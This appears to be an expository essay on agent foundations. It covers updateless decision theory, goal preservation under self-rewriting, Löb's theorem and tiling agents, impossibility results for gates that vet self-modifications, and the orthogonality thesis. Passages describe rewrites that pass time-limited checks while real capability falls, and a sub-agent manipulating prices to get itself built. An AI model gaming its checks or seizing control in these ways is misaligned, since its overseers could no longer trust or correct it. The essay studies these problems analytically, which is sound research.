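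A strange prior can do more harm. Suppose an agent starts out believing there is a 50% chance that it will find itself in a world run by lizards, who will reward it richly if its policy is to refuse muggings on Earth. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse every mugging. An ordinary agent would see that it was on Earth and stop taking the lizards into account.

Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning, under which an agent chooses its policy on day *t* with the beliefs it would have had on an earlier day *f*(*t*). Because *f*(*t*) grows without limit, the agent eventually takes into account everything it learns. If *f*(*t*) is *t*/2, an agent that calculates the digit on day 100 keeps paying until day 200 and then stops. But on day 1, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it never stops.

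Demski answers this objection by arguing that an agent should keep following its prior only if the prior is good, and that real agents are still finding out which prior they ought to have. Demski also suggests treating the odd and even worlds as parties to a bargain, who might agree to pay the predictor some of the time. A critic in the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* replied that this just divides the offers between two approaches, since for any single offer the agent either lets the digit affect its choice or doesn't.

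Another commenter there would keep the prior for questions about physics and learn freely about logic. A commenter on Soto's post proposes something similar because it never discourages clear thinking. Such an agent would refuse to pay once it had calculated that the digit was odd, so it would miss the chance of $10,000 that comes with being willing to pay. But the second commenter doubts that such offers will be common, and notes that the agent could sometimes build another agent that pays. Soto answers that there is no sharp line between computations and observations. For example, an agent that reads the digit off a calculator's screen seems to have done both. And if the agent wants to build something that pays, it has to decide before it has done much thinking, so the commitment may be a bad one.

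### Theorems and conjectures

When Demski defended open-minded updatelessness in 2024, it was only a conjecture that an updateless agent would choose to remain updateless. *Understanding Trust* proves this under certain assumptions, mainly that an agent's success depends only on the policy it ends up following, not on how it came to follow it. The proof is then short for Dai's 2010 version. Any policy that involves self-modification produces the same behaviour as some policy that doesn't, so it can't score higher.

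The proof for the version that chooses each response separately is longer and needs stronger assumptions. One assumption is that the agent estimates the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* challenges its main assumption. A person's decision to program an AI to do something may correlate mostly with those of other people and other evolved species. If that AI makes the same decision for itself a thousand years later, its choice may correlate mostly with those of other advanced AIs. An agent whose prior recognises this difference could prefer to settle the later choice now. Demski replied that results of this kind always depend on assumptions, and that this one seems natural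 for an updateless theory.

These theorems assume a suitable prior. For agents with logical uncertainty, Demski and colleagues offer only conjectures, which they illustrate with a biased coin. The agent sees some practice tosses before the predictor makes a similar offer, with stakes of $10 and $100. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the best policy is to use them to estimate the coin's bias, and to pay unless the chance of the losing side is above 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its calculations like the practice tosses, and use them unless it has a good reason not to. That would limit the harm from a bad early prior.

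They don't yet know how to achieve this, partly because it is unclear what a logically uncertain agent "observes" when it thinks. One option is to count all of its beliefs as the observation. But a statement listing all of an inductor's prices for tomorrow is far longer than any statement it prices today. Sam Eisenstat found a way to assign probabilities to these long statements so that each day's change in prices counts as an ordinary update. His conditions still allow an inductor to be certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, which is plainly wrong.

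*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned draft, offers a proof that for some learning agents, any advantage they see in rewriting themselves averages out to zero over time. The most general version of the proof requires the agent to try every relevant combination of actions infinitely often, so it is no use to an agent that makes only one choice, as the draft acknowledges.

More recent proposals change how the agent weighs possible worlds. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* entry, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probability without fully updating on evidence. It lists a November 2025 post on Geometric UDT. This theory, which Demski describes in *Coherent Care*, divides the possible worlds into groups that represent different views of what the agent might care about. It rules out any policy that could be improved for one group without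 making another worse off. With a single group, this is ordinary updateless decision theory. If the odd and even worlds are in separate groups, the theory allows either paying or refusing, since paying helps one group and hurts the other.

*Coherent Care* also acknowledges that updateless theories in general recommend a policy only after someone has supplied a prior, and that one of the main open questions is which mathematical truths the prior should already include. Anyone who built an updateless value-fixed optimiser would therefore have to choose a prior as well as a utility function. Two such optimisers with the same utility function could respond differently to the same predictor if only one of their priors included the fact that the digit was odd.

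## Keeping one objective through unlimited self-modification

An agent that can rewrite its own code might not keep the utility function and prior it was given. The usual reassurance is that the agent will choose to protect its objective. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the standard version of this argument in 2008, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and can see that he would kill some after taking it.

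More generally, an agent with utility function U that is considering a switch to V compares

E[U | keep U] with E[U | switch to V]

Both sides use U, the function the agent has when it decides, so switching to V usually scores lower and the agent keeps U.

This can fail if someone rewards the change. Suppose the pill would lead Gandhi to kill one person, and a reliable stranger promises to save a thousand lives if he takes it. His present values then favour taking the pill. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorems by assuming fairness, meaning that only an agent's behaviour affects its success.

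Even when nobody is paying the agent to change its objective, the argument that it will keep that objective assumes that it can identify the objective, foresee what a change will do and carry the change out correctly. Gandhi can easily refuse a pill that would make him want to kill because he knows what he values and what the pill does.

An agent may not know which part of itself contains its objective. *Embedded Agency* describes agents that have to reason about themselves as physical parts of the world, and no part of a physical agent need correspond exactly to its utility function. Suppose an agent's behaviour depends on a written goal and a hundred hand-tuned shortcuts. If it copies the goal and deletes the shortcuts, it is hard to say whether it has kept its objective.

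An agent has difficulty predicting the effects of rewriting itself because the most useful rewrites make it better at thinking than the version that approves them. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that earlier formal work on when rational agents preserve their goals assumes that outcomes can be evaluated. They ask whether any program that always finishes could do this. An agent can also make a mistake when carrying out the rewrite, such as getting a digit of its utility function wrong, even if it has every reason to copy the function accurately. Even with perfect copying, learning a mathematical fact can put an agent in conflict with its later self while both have the same utility function.

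### The Goldbach machine

Vladimir Nesov, who replaced the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, has questioned whether an agent can identify its objective even in principle. He raised the question in a LessWrong discussion, under a post urging philosophers to quickly settle what values a powerful AI should have.

Nesov had once assumed that people have some "preference" that others could extract and give to an AI to optimise. He came to think that a decision problem has many more essential parts, including a prior, so preference is only one module among several. An agent can use its other modules to judge whether to replace any one of them, including its preference. He concluded that people can't know what they care about. They can only guess and design heuristics, or fallible rules, for working it out, and an AI built to serve people would be one of these heuristics.

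Another commenter found this bizarre. The commenter argued that a human mind is a computer of finite complexity, so a mind with a complete description of itself would know what it cares about, except for logical uncertainty that powerful mathematics might reduce. The commenter also asked whether a "paperclipper", a hypothetical AI that values only paperclips, could know what it cares about, and if so, how a person is different.

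Nesov answered that even the paperclipper can't know, at least while it still has to decide how to improve itself. He also objected to the phrase "up to logical uncertainty", arguing that reducing logical uncertainty brings an agent closer to what it wants only if it already knows that it cares about logic. Otherwise, he said, the phrase is as unhelpful as saying that everyone knows what they should do up to moral uncertainty.

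The commenter refused to accept that anyone might fail to care about logic in that sense, and gave the cleaner example of an AI whose task is to prove Goldbach's conjecture from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The commenter thought this AI would surely not be confused about its own version of morality.

Nesov replied by asking what should guide the machine's self-improvement, and how it should convert the Sun into computing hardware when it can't work out all the consequences of trying. He asked what counts as "actually proving" the conjecture, and whether quantum suicide would count. (In that scheme, a machine guesses at random and destroys itself in every branch of a quantum universe where the guess is wrong, so that only successful copies remain.) He also asked when the machine should risk an action that might damage its hardware, or a change to its inference system that might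 make the proof take longer than the physical universe allows. He saw heuristics everywhere and no easy method for deciding.

Some of these questions are easier than they look. The machine's designers can fix what counts as a proof by defining success as printing a string of symbols that a particular short proof-checking program accepts. How best to use the Sun is then a question about means, partly empirical and partly logical, and the machine can be uncertain about it in the same way that the digit agent is uncertain about π. The commenter would be right if all the questions were like these.

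But a proof checker doesn't determine whether success in one quantum branch is enough, or whether a likely proof in a thousand years is better than an unlikely one tomorrow. The designers could add rules for these cases to the utility function, but they would still have to supply a prior and a decision theory, which a utility function doesn't contain. So Nesov is right that a goal stated in one sentence leaves much of the agent unspecified. It seems more natural to say that the designers haven't finished specifying the objective, which doesn't make it unknowable.

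Wei Dai was sympathetic to Nesov but asked whether there only seem to be heuristics at every level because nobody has looked deeply enough. He suggested that someone might yet have an insight that makes everything clear. Nesov thought this possible but implausible, because it would take too much certainty to conclude that something is the thing itself and not a heuristic for it.

Dai then asked whether a person can't know what is right because they can't fully work out the definition, or because they can't define "right" precisely at all. If only the first were true, people would be in the digit agent's position. Nesov answered "both", but singled out the lack of a definition. This puzzled Dai, because a heuristic is usually an approximate solution to some precisely stated problem, and he asked how an agent could design heuristics without such a problem. Nesov answered that the agent would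 use its current heuristics, even though it knows they are fallible. He didn't know what "right" refers to, since knowing would amount to having a definition.

Dai observed that people are already in this situation. If that doesn't change before someone builds a friendly AI, the best anyone can expect is something like a group of uploaded human minds improving themselves as well as they can. Dai tended to agree with this, while giving better odds of a breakthrough, but didn't think it amounted to a theory of what morality is. Nesov replied that people have to settle for this answer if it is all they can say about morality for now.

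A value-fixed optimiser can't work the way Nesov describes, because its designers have to exempt at least the definition of its objective from revision. The Goldbach machine suggests that they can do this when success has a short, exact test.

### What a faster inference system is worth

In the same discussion, Nesov imagined a rewrite that would make an agent much faster at inferring useful facts but add a tiny chance that its inference system is inconsistent, in which case it could prove anything. An agent that cared only about correct reasoning would refuse the rewrite, while one that cared about results might accept it.

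To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose the Goldbach machine has a 0.60 chance of finishing its proof with its present system. With a faster system the chance is 0.90, provided the new system is sound. There is a 0.02 probability that it is unsound, in which case the machine fails. Its chance of success after the rewrite is

0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882

so it should accept.

The machine can avoid much of this risk by keeping its original proof checker and rewriting only the search. An unsound search might then waste time, but the checker would reject any invalid proof it produced. An agent can't protect itself this way if its objective, such as the welfare of a population over centuries, has no short test of success.

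Suppose the machine makes 35 rewrites, each with an independent 0.02 chance of being unsound. The probability that all of them are sound is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. A rewrite is worth the risk only if it multiplies the chance of finishing by more than 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Starting from 0.60, the chance of finishing can grow by that factor at most 25 times without exceeding 1. A machine that estimates the risks correctly will therefore make at most 25 rewrites, and its overall chance of success will never fall below 0.60.

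An open-ended objective has no such ceiling. Suppose each sound rewrite doubles the good an agent can do, but each rewrite has a 2% chance of being unsound and permanently reducing that good to zero. Each rewrite then multiplies expected utility by 2 × 0.98 = 1.96, so an expected-utility maximiser accepts every one. After 35 rewrites, its expected utility is about 17 billion times what it was. After 350, the chance that it is still doing any good is less than one in a thousand. The goal-preservation argument doesn't prevent this outcome, because accepting each rewrite maximises expected utility under the agent's present objective.

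### Surviving infinitely many rewrites

A value-fixed optimiser that is meant to last forever needs some positive chance of getting through infinitely many rewrites with its objective intact. Let *r*ₖ be the risk that rewrite *k* corrupts the objective. Suppose that the risks are independent and that each is less than 1. The chance of surviving the first *n* rewrites is

S*ₙ* = (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₙ)

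This stays above some positive number forever if, and only if, the sum *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + … is finite.

Each factor 1 − *r* is at most e⁻ʳ, so their product S*ₙ* is at most e raised to the power −(*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ). If the sum grows without limit, this bound goes to zero, and so does S*ₙ*.

If the sum is finite, the risks after some step N add up to less than ½. The chance that at least one of several accidents happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the agent has at least a ½ chance of surviving every step after N. Its chance of surviving the first N steps is also positive, because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers.

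It isn't enough for the risk to shrink towards zero. It has to shrink quickly enough, as these examples show:

| Risk of rewrite *k* | Survival after 35 rewrites | After a million | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 0.02/*k* | 92% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.02/*k*² | 97% | 97% | 97% |

If the risk of losing the objective at the *k*th rewrite is 0.02/*k*, the chance that the objective survives takes about 600 trillion rewrites to fall to 50%, but it still tends to zero. An agent that has kept its objective through a million rewrites could easily have this risk or the much lower risk of 0.02/*k*², so a good record can't show that the objective will last.

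Redundancy is one way to make the risk shrink quickly. Suppose each proposed rewrite has a 0.02 chance of containing a dangerous error, and each of several independent checks misses such an error one time in ten. With *m* checks, the risk is 0.02 × 10⁻ᵐ. To bring this down to 0.02/*k*², the agent needs

*m* ≥ 2 log₁₀ *k*

That means 6 checks for the thousandth rewrite, 12 for the millionth and 24 for the trillionth. Checking takes very little work because the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of rewrites. But with half as many checks, the risk would be 0.02/*k* and the agent would eventually fail.

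Stored copies of the utility function can work in a similar way. Suppose each copy has an independent 0.1 chance of damage between inspections, and at each inspection the agent restores all the copies to the majority version. With *m* copies, the chance that most of them are damaged is at most 0.6ᵐ. About 55 copies would bring this bound below one in a trillion, which is 1/*k*² at the millionth inspection (*k* = 10⁶).

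Both schemes depend on the checks failing independently. Suppose one rewrite in a million contains an error that none of the checks can detect, because the same people designed them all or because they all rely on the same axioms. Adding more checks can't reduce the risk per rewrite below one in a million. The agent's chance of avoiding such an error is then at most about 37% over a million rewrites and about 1 in 20,000 over ten million.

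Dependence between successive rewrites can reduce the total risk. If the only danger is a single flaw in the axioms, which has a 2% chance of being there from the start, the total risk is 2% even over infinitely many rewrites. The finite-sum condition also covers this case if *r*ₖ is the chance of failure at step *k* given no earlier failure.

A harder problem is that an agent searching for rewrites that pass its checks will tend to find ones whose errors the checks miss, rather than a random sample. A check that misses one ordinary error in ten may miss nearly all the errors in rewrites found this way.

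### Checks that always finish

Moser and colleagues prove that this problem has no general solution. They study gates, which are programs that always finish and either accept or reject each proposed rewrite. If improvement depends on what a program does over unlimited time, no gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else.

In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. Someone proposes a rewrite that runs the gate, the program that accepts or rejects rewrites, on the rewrite's own code. The rewrite then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. It is an improvement only if it is rejected, so the gate is wrong either way. The proof that no program can solve the halting problem uses the same trick.

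Moser and colleagues show that the gate can fail even when it only has to pick one improvement from a list. Their list starts with a program that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if it doesn't, followed by infinitely many copies of the current program.

Randomness doesn't help either. If a randomised gate were right at least two times in three about every possible rewrite, simulating all its possible coin tosses and taking the majority verdict would give a perfect gate. So no check, however redundant, can guarantee an error rate of one in ten for both good and bad rewrites across all possible programs. Keeping the gate secret makes it harder for an opponent to construct a bad rewrite, but one still exists. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, because a human isn't a program that always finishes.

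Half of what the gate was supposed to do is easy, since a gate that rejects every change never accepts a bad one. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is more useful because it accepts any rewrite that it can prove raises expected utility. If its proof system is sound, it never accepts a bad change, but Moser and colleagues show that every such design misses infinitely many good changes. To prove that a rewrite is better, the machine may have to prove that the current program will never succeed, and no set of axioms can supply all such proofs. Designers who care much more about safety than progress might accept this limitation.

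Most practical systems use time limits instead. If the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, and there are finitely many possible rewrites, a gate can test them all. A rewrite can no longer run the gate inside itself, because the gate takes longer than the time limit. The gate's results are then always correct, but only for the time-limited score.

Moser and colleagues illustrate the danger with a series of programs. The first program can solve all ten tasks in a set, but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each rewrite makes the program fast at one more task and unable to do another. After five rewrites, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. The gate accepts every rewrite, although nobody is trying to fool it and the definition of the true score never changes. Occasional tests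 with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. How fast the loss can grow if the source of the rewrites adapts to the testing schedule is still an open question.

Initial tests of a self-modifying agent can't rule out later problems. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two agents with the same language model, initial test results and first successor. One can go on to solve a further task, while the other never improves again. This result concerns progress rather than objectives, but it suggests that examining the first rewrite isn't enough to certify that a long series of them will preserve an objective.

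### Why an agent can't vouch for its own proofs

Proof seems to reduce the risk at each step to exactly zero, which would satisfy the finite-sum condition for any number of rewrites. But proof becomes difficult when the new program will itself approve further rewrites. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, the original agent then has to prove that the conclusions of every later agent will be true.

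Let T be a set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic. Suppose a program X does nothing dangerous itself and accepts a successor only if T proves that the successor is safe. A safe program, by definition, does nothing dangerous and accepts only safe successors. Anyone who trusts T can see that X is safe. But can X prove this in T? It would have to prove, for every program Y,

if T proves that Y is safe, then Y is safe.

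Let Y be a plainly dangerous program that T proves is unsafe. From the line above, T could then prove that T doesn't prove Y safe. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a theory that fails to prove even one statement must be consistent. T would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. So X can't prove that X is safe, and it will refuse an exact copy of itself as a successor.

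The general result is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955. For any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

To prove this, suppose T proves that conditional, and add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The extended theory can prove that T doesn't prove φ. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "φ is false" to T causes a contradiction only if T proves φ. By Gödel's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. The extended theory is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

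An agent that reasons in T can thus prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ" only if it can already prove φ. This doesn't help it trust a successor, which is valuable because it will find proofs that the agent hasn't found.

Engineers routinely prove things about programs without meeting this obstacle, because they examine the details of a particular program. They might show, for instance, that a counter falls each time round a loop and that the loop stops at zero. An agent might be able to do this for its first successor, especially if it chooses one that is easy to analyse, but not for its millionth, which a much more capable agent will design on principles that don't exist yet. For later successors it needs a general argument that each agent is safe because a safe agent approved it, and Löb's theorem blocks this argument.

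People trust their own reasoning without proving it sound, but they make mistakes too often to preserve an objective through a billion rewrites. Even with an independent risk of only one in a million per rewrite, the chance of getting through all of them is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

### Tiling agents

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which approve similar agents in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. The most straightforward design fails for the reason just given, known as the Löbian obstacle.

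One partial remedy is to give the first agent stronger axioms than its successor. If an agent reasons in T plus the axiom "T is sound", it can trust a successor that reasons in T alone. Repeating this gives a sequence of theories, each of which adds the axiom that the one below it is sound. An agent that starts a hundred theories above T can have a hundred generations of successors, but each must use a weaker theory than the last, and the final one can't trust any successor that reasons as it does. A sequence that descends forever avoids this limit, but it allows the procrastination paradox, in which every agent leaves a button for a later one to press and it never gets pressed.

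Another approach is to alter the rule for accepting successors. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) starts with a program that accepts provably safe successors but fails to prove itself safe, then restores the program's trust in itself with a small change. The paper leaves open how far this repair extends to richer agents.

A third remedy replaces proof with probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 post, presented a result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They showed that a reasoner can have coherent probabilities P such that, for any statement φ and any rational numbers *a* and *b*,

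if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1

The reasoner therefore knows its own probabilities to any finite accuracy. It can't know them exactly, because that would bring back paradoxes such as "the probability of this statement is below 50%". Demski and colleagues note that this system is not computationally feasible, although logical inductors offer a computable approximation to this kind of self-knowledge.

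They credit Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. An agent can be 98% confident that its successor's conclusions are true without having to believe each of them. But the remaining 2% is the same kind of risk as in Nesov's trade-off. If each generation adds a new 2% doubt, the risk accumulates until the objective is almost certainly lost. If every generation has the same doubt about a shared set of axioms, the total stays at 2%. An agent that gives up proof therefore has to know both the source and the size of its doubts.

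### Trust as having no wish to interfere

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues build on Armstrong's observation and define trust without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent's earlier versions trust its later ones when some available modifications would remove those properties.

They warn that a single property is unlikely to tile by itself. Any argument that an agent will keep its objective depends on other features of the agent, such as its decision rule, also lasting. Nesov's modules raise a similar difficulty, because designers who want to keep one module fixed have to consider all the others that influence it.

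Their theorem for the 2010 version of updateless decision theory doesn't satisfy them, because an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never has to trust a later decision. They want a result that respects the Vingean principle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. It requires an agent to be able to trust its successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do.

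The more demanding theorem concerns the version that chooses each response separately. Its proof compares a rewrite with an imitation of it. Suppose a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it will press a certain button tomorrow. It could instead fake the rewiring, so well that no outsider can tell, and then press the button tomorrow by choice. Under the fairness assumption, both options are worth the same. If pressing the button will be the best choice, the unmodified robot can be expected to press it anyway. If something else will be better, rewiring only prevents the robot from doing it, so the robot gains nothing by rewiring itself.

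The proof severely limits rewrites. Each rewrite fixes the agent's response to exactly one future observation, can't force any further rewrites, and is certain to work as intended, so the model can't represent a 0.02 chance of error. Demski and colleagues expect to relax these limits but not remove them, because an agent that learns from experience can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is without observing the consequences forever.

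The theorem rules out only a strict preference for rewriting. An indifferent agent could still rewrite itself, so its designers would need to add a tie-breaking rule.

Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update*, from January 2026, describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, meant to make the model more realistic. The paper drops the special class of self-modifying actions with guaranteed effects. Instead, the agent believes that every action has some chance of disrupting its computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement. It fits real machines better, since a power cut or a magnet can alter a program that nobody meant to change. But a theorem about an agent's preferences can't establish how often accidents happen. An agent that doesn't want to change its objective could still lose it if the risks of its ordinary actions add up to infinity.

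Agents with logical uncertainty remain the hardest case. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result by Sam Eisenstat for a decision theory based on logical induction. His 2026 research description, on the *Abram Demski* page of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, still refers to "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, the draft that extends the theorem to learning agents, shows that if an agent misjudges the value of its own future best choice by at most ε, and the theorem's other assumptions hold exactly, it can't prefer a rewrite by more than ε. The agent can also find out what irreversible rewrites are worth without performing them, by trying the imitations instead.

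However, the draft guarantees only that the average advantage is zero, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the advantages have a finite sum. Suppose a rewrite looks attractive only at steps that are perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). By step one million, this has happened a thousand times. The proportion of such steps keeps falling towards zero, but the number of rewrites grows without limit. If the agent made all of them, and each had an independent 0.02 chance of corrupting the objective, it would eventually lose its objective with probability 1.

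The draft also assumes that a rewritten agent keeps using the same logical inductor. If a successor had its own inductor, it would assign different probabilities, and its predecessor would have to judge choices that rest on beliefs the predecessor doesn't share. The draft suggests the two might communicate about which comparisons the successor must learn to make correctly, but it leaves that problem open.

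## Whether beliefs and values can be kept apart

An agent can keep its objective through a rewrite only if the objective is separate from the beliefs that the rewrite improves. The usual support for assuming this separation is the Orthogonality Thesis. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky's strong form adds that a strange goal makes an intelligent agent no harder to build, apart from any difficulty in computing the goal.

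The opposite view, which Jessica Taylor associates with the philosopher Nick Land, is that final goals converge as intelligence increases. Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the Diagonality Thesis and rejects both it and strong orthogonality. Taylor's alternative, the Obliqueness Thesis, holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without giving all agents the same ones. On this view, agents do not divide neatly into values that intelligence leaves unchanged and beliefs that it brings into agreement.

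The names come from picturing intelligence and goals as directions on a graph. Taylor roughly guesses that the true relationship is only 3 degrees from the diagonal, but admits that it is unclear what this number measures. One reader instead guessed 60 degrees.

### Reasoning about an undefined utility

Taylor's clearest model is the logical inductor, whose prices for mathematical statements change as its traders find proofs and patterns. Taylor imagines adding a symbol for utility to the theory the inductor reasons about. Further reasoning then changes the prices of statements containing the symbol, and so changes how the agent interprets it.

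Suppose designers add a symbol *u*, which can only equal 0 or 1, and some axioms about it. On day 10, "*u*(A) = 1" costs 70¢ and "*u*(B) = 1" costs 50¢. The agent therefore values A at 0.7 and prefers it to act C, which is worth 0.6 for certain. Later it finds a long proof that exactly one of *u*(A) and *u*(B) equals 1. The two prices must now add up to $1, and they settle at 55¢ and 45¢, so the agent switches to C.

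Suppose also that the axioms never determine which of the two equals 1. The proof then forces the prices to fall by 20¢ in total, but the axioms don't determine how that fall is divided. An inductor with its traders in a different order might settle at 65¢ and 35¢ and keep choosing A. The fall in the total is an ordinary correction, like finding a flaw in a chess move. The definition allows both results, so the division is neither a correction nor a departure from the definition.

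The agent can't avoid this by labelling the open statements as its values and freezing their prices. Taylor points out that it is hard to know in advance which statements the axioms leave open. Even the prices of open statements have to keep changing to stay consistent with one another.

The argument doesn't apply when the utility function is a program that always halts, because the axioms then determine each of its values and the inductor's estimates converge on them. Taylor replies that the agent's other beliefs still wouldn't all converge with those of other agents. As with Act D, two inductors with the same objective could disagree permanently about what an act is worth. Designers who gave a machine their utility function but not their prior could therefore disagree with it forever about what to do. A fixed prior over logic might solve this, but Taylor reports that researchers at the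 institute tried for some time to find a Bayesian interpretation of logical induction and failed.

One reader thought Yudkowsky had already allowed for this, since the strong thesis makes an exception for goals that are hard to compute. If the best way to pursue a goal depends on an undecidable statement, the goal inherits the undecidability. The reader added that people can act on evidence short of proof. If someone showed that the axioms can't settle a famous conjecture, people would keep relying on whichever answer they found more likely. Both points seem right, but the exception then covers many goals, because almost any ambitious objective depends on mathematics the agent hasn't worked out.

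### Moving weight between probability and utility

Taylor's second argument is that the same choices fit many combinations of beliefs and values. Take any fact *e*, and write [*e*] for 1 in worlds where it holds and 0 in worlds where it doesn't. Give a second agent these probabilities and utilities:

P′(*w*) ∝ P(*w*) × (1 + [*e*])

U′ = U / (1 + [*e*])

Compared with the first agent, the second thinks worlds with *e* are twice as likely relative to worlds without *e*, and values everything in them half as much. The two differences cancel when it multiplies probability by utility.

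The digit agent provides an example with two worlds. Let *e* be "the digit is odd". The first agent gives each world a probability of 1/2, while the second gives the odd world 2/3 and the even world 1/3.

| Act | First agent: odd | First agent: even | Expected | Second agent: odd | Second agent: even | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 33.3 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |
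| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 40 |

The second agent's expected value for each act is two-thirds of the first agent's, so both agents rank the acts in the same order and choose C.

This works only if each outcome records whether the digit was odd, an unstated requirement of Taylor's formula. The second agent values a payment of 60 at 30 in one world and 60 in the other. If an outcome were just a sum of money, the agent would have to give that sum a single value. It would then prefer A to B, as long as it valued 100 above 0, because it thinks "odd" more likely, whereas the first agent is indifferent between them.

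At the extreme, Taylor suggests, we could describe every agent as maximising the same quantity and differing only in its beliefs about what increases that quantity. Few people would say that intelligence has no effect on an agent's beliefs, so Taylor suspects that it affects values too. Taylor considers this argument weaker than some of the others, because someone could reply that some of an agent's beliefs also stay fixed.

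Yudkowsky's defence of orthogonality relies on a similar exchange. He asks people to imagine having a reason to make paperclips, such as aliens who will reward them for it. If people could make paperclips well for a reward, a mind could presumably make them just as well for their own sake. Taylor accepts this but notes that a more intelligent person would revise their beliefs about which aliens give rewards and what they reward, so their paperclip-making would change.

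Learning can sometimes make the two agents in the table choose differently. Suppose both use logical inductors and face a long series of remote digits of π, half of them odd. The second agent's price for "odd" will fall from 67¢ towards 50¢. If its utilities stay the same, A is then worth 25, B 50 and C 45, so it switches to B while the first agent keeps choosing C. An onlooker could still say that the second agent's utilities had changed, but would have to suppose that they changed whenever it learned something about π. Learning can't correct prices in this way for statements that the axioms leave open, so the division between belief and value can stay arbitrary for those statements.

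### Which agents could have a utility function

Taylor also argues that coherence depends on intelligence. No agent can calculate expected utilities exactly in a complex environment, so agents with little computing power will usually have inconsistent preferences. More capable agents tend to remove these inconsistencies, since others could exploit them. On this view, a simple agent has no utility function to preserve, because agents acquire one by becoming more intelligent.

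One critic replied that orthogonality survives in its weaker form. For any coherent utility function over a roughly accurate description of the world, some path of learning should lead to an arbitrarily intelligent agent with that utility function. The critic saw one possible exception: part of an agent might develop aims of its own and take control. A search through huge numbers of programs might find one that does this, such as a logical inductor's trader that manipulates prices to get itself built in the real world. Taylor treats this danger as evidence that simple ways of separating beliefs from values fail, while the critic was confident that designers could build in a defence.

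Another reader objected that intractable goals are not odd, since people constantly want things they can't achieve. Taylor answered with examples in which the agent can't even form the goal. An animal that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty, and an animal whose brain isn't complex enough is unlikely to have the values of a social species. The reader accepted this but pointed out that an agent can understand a goal without being able to calculate how to achieve it, as chess players do.

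Building a value-fixed optimiser requires only the weaker form of orthogonality, because just one suitable agent has to be possible. Taylor's arguments count more heavily against the hope that an agent will keep its starting values without special care to preserve them.

### When the old terms stop fitting the world

An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers agents whose goals refer to things in their ontology. If such an agent adopts a better ontology, its goal may no longer be well defined, and it has to resolve this before it can plan.

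The obvious solution is a translation *T* that takes each state *s* in the new ontology to a state in the old one. The agent can then keep using its original utility function:

U_new(*s*) = U_old(*T*(*s*))

This is easy when the new description only adds detail. It is harder when the two descriptions conflict, which Taylor calls warping. In one of Taylor's examples, someone discovers that a house has more rooms than they believed, and that the rooms are connected differently. If their objective is to keep every bedroom warm, they have more bedrooms to heat, but this follows from the objective they already had.

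Taylor's other example is the change from Newton's physics to relativity. Suppose an agent's objective is for lamps on two spacecraft, a light-second apart, to come on at the same moment. In Newton's physics, whether they do is the same for every observer. In relativity, lamps that come on together for the crews come on about a tenth of a second apart for an observer travelling from one craft towards the other at a tenth of the speed of light. The agent could use the crews' point of view, the observer's or its programmers'. These all give nearly the same answer at the low speeds its designers had in mind, but the objective doesn't specify which to use.

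If the agent picks the crews' point of view, it makes a choice that its old definition left open. This isn't value drift, because the definition never ruled that view out, and it isn't a discovery, because no further calculation could have shown that view to be the right one. It would be drift if the agent decided that it no longer matters when the lamps come on, because every reasonable translation of the old objective rules that out.

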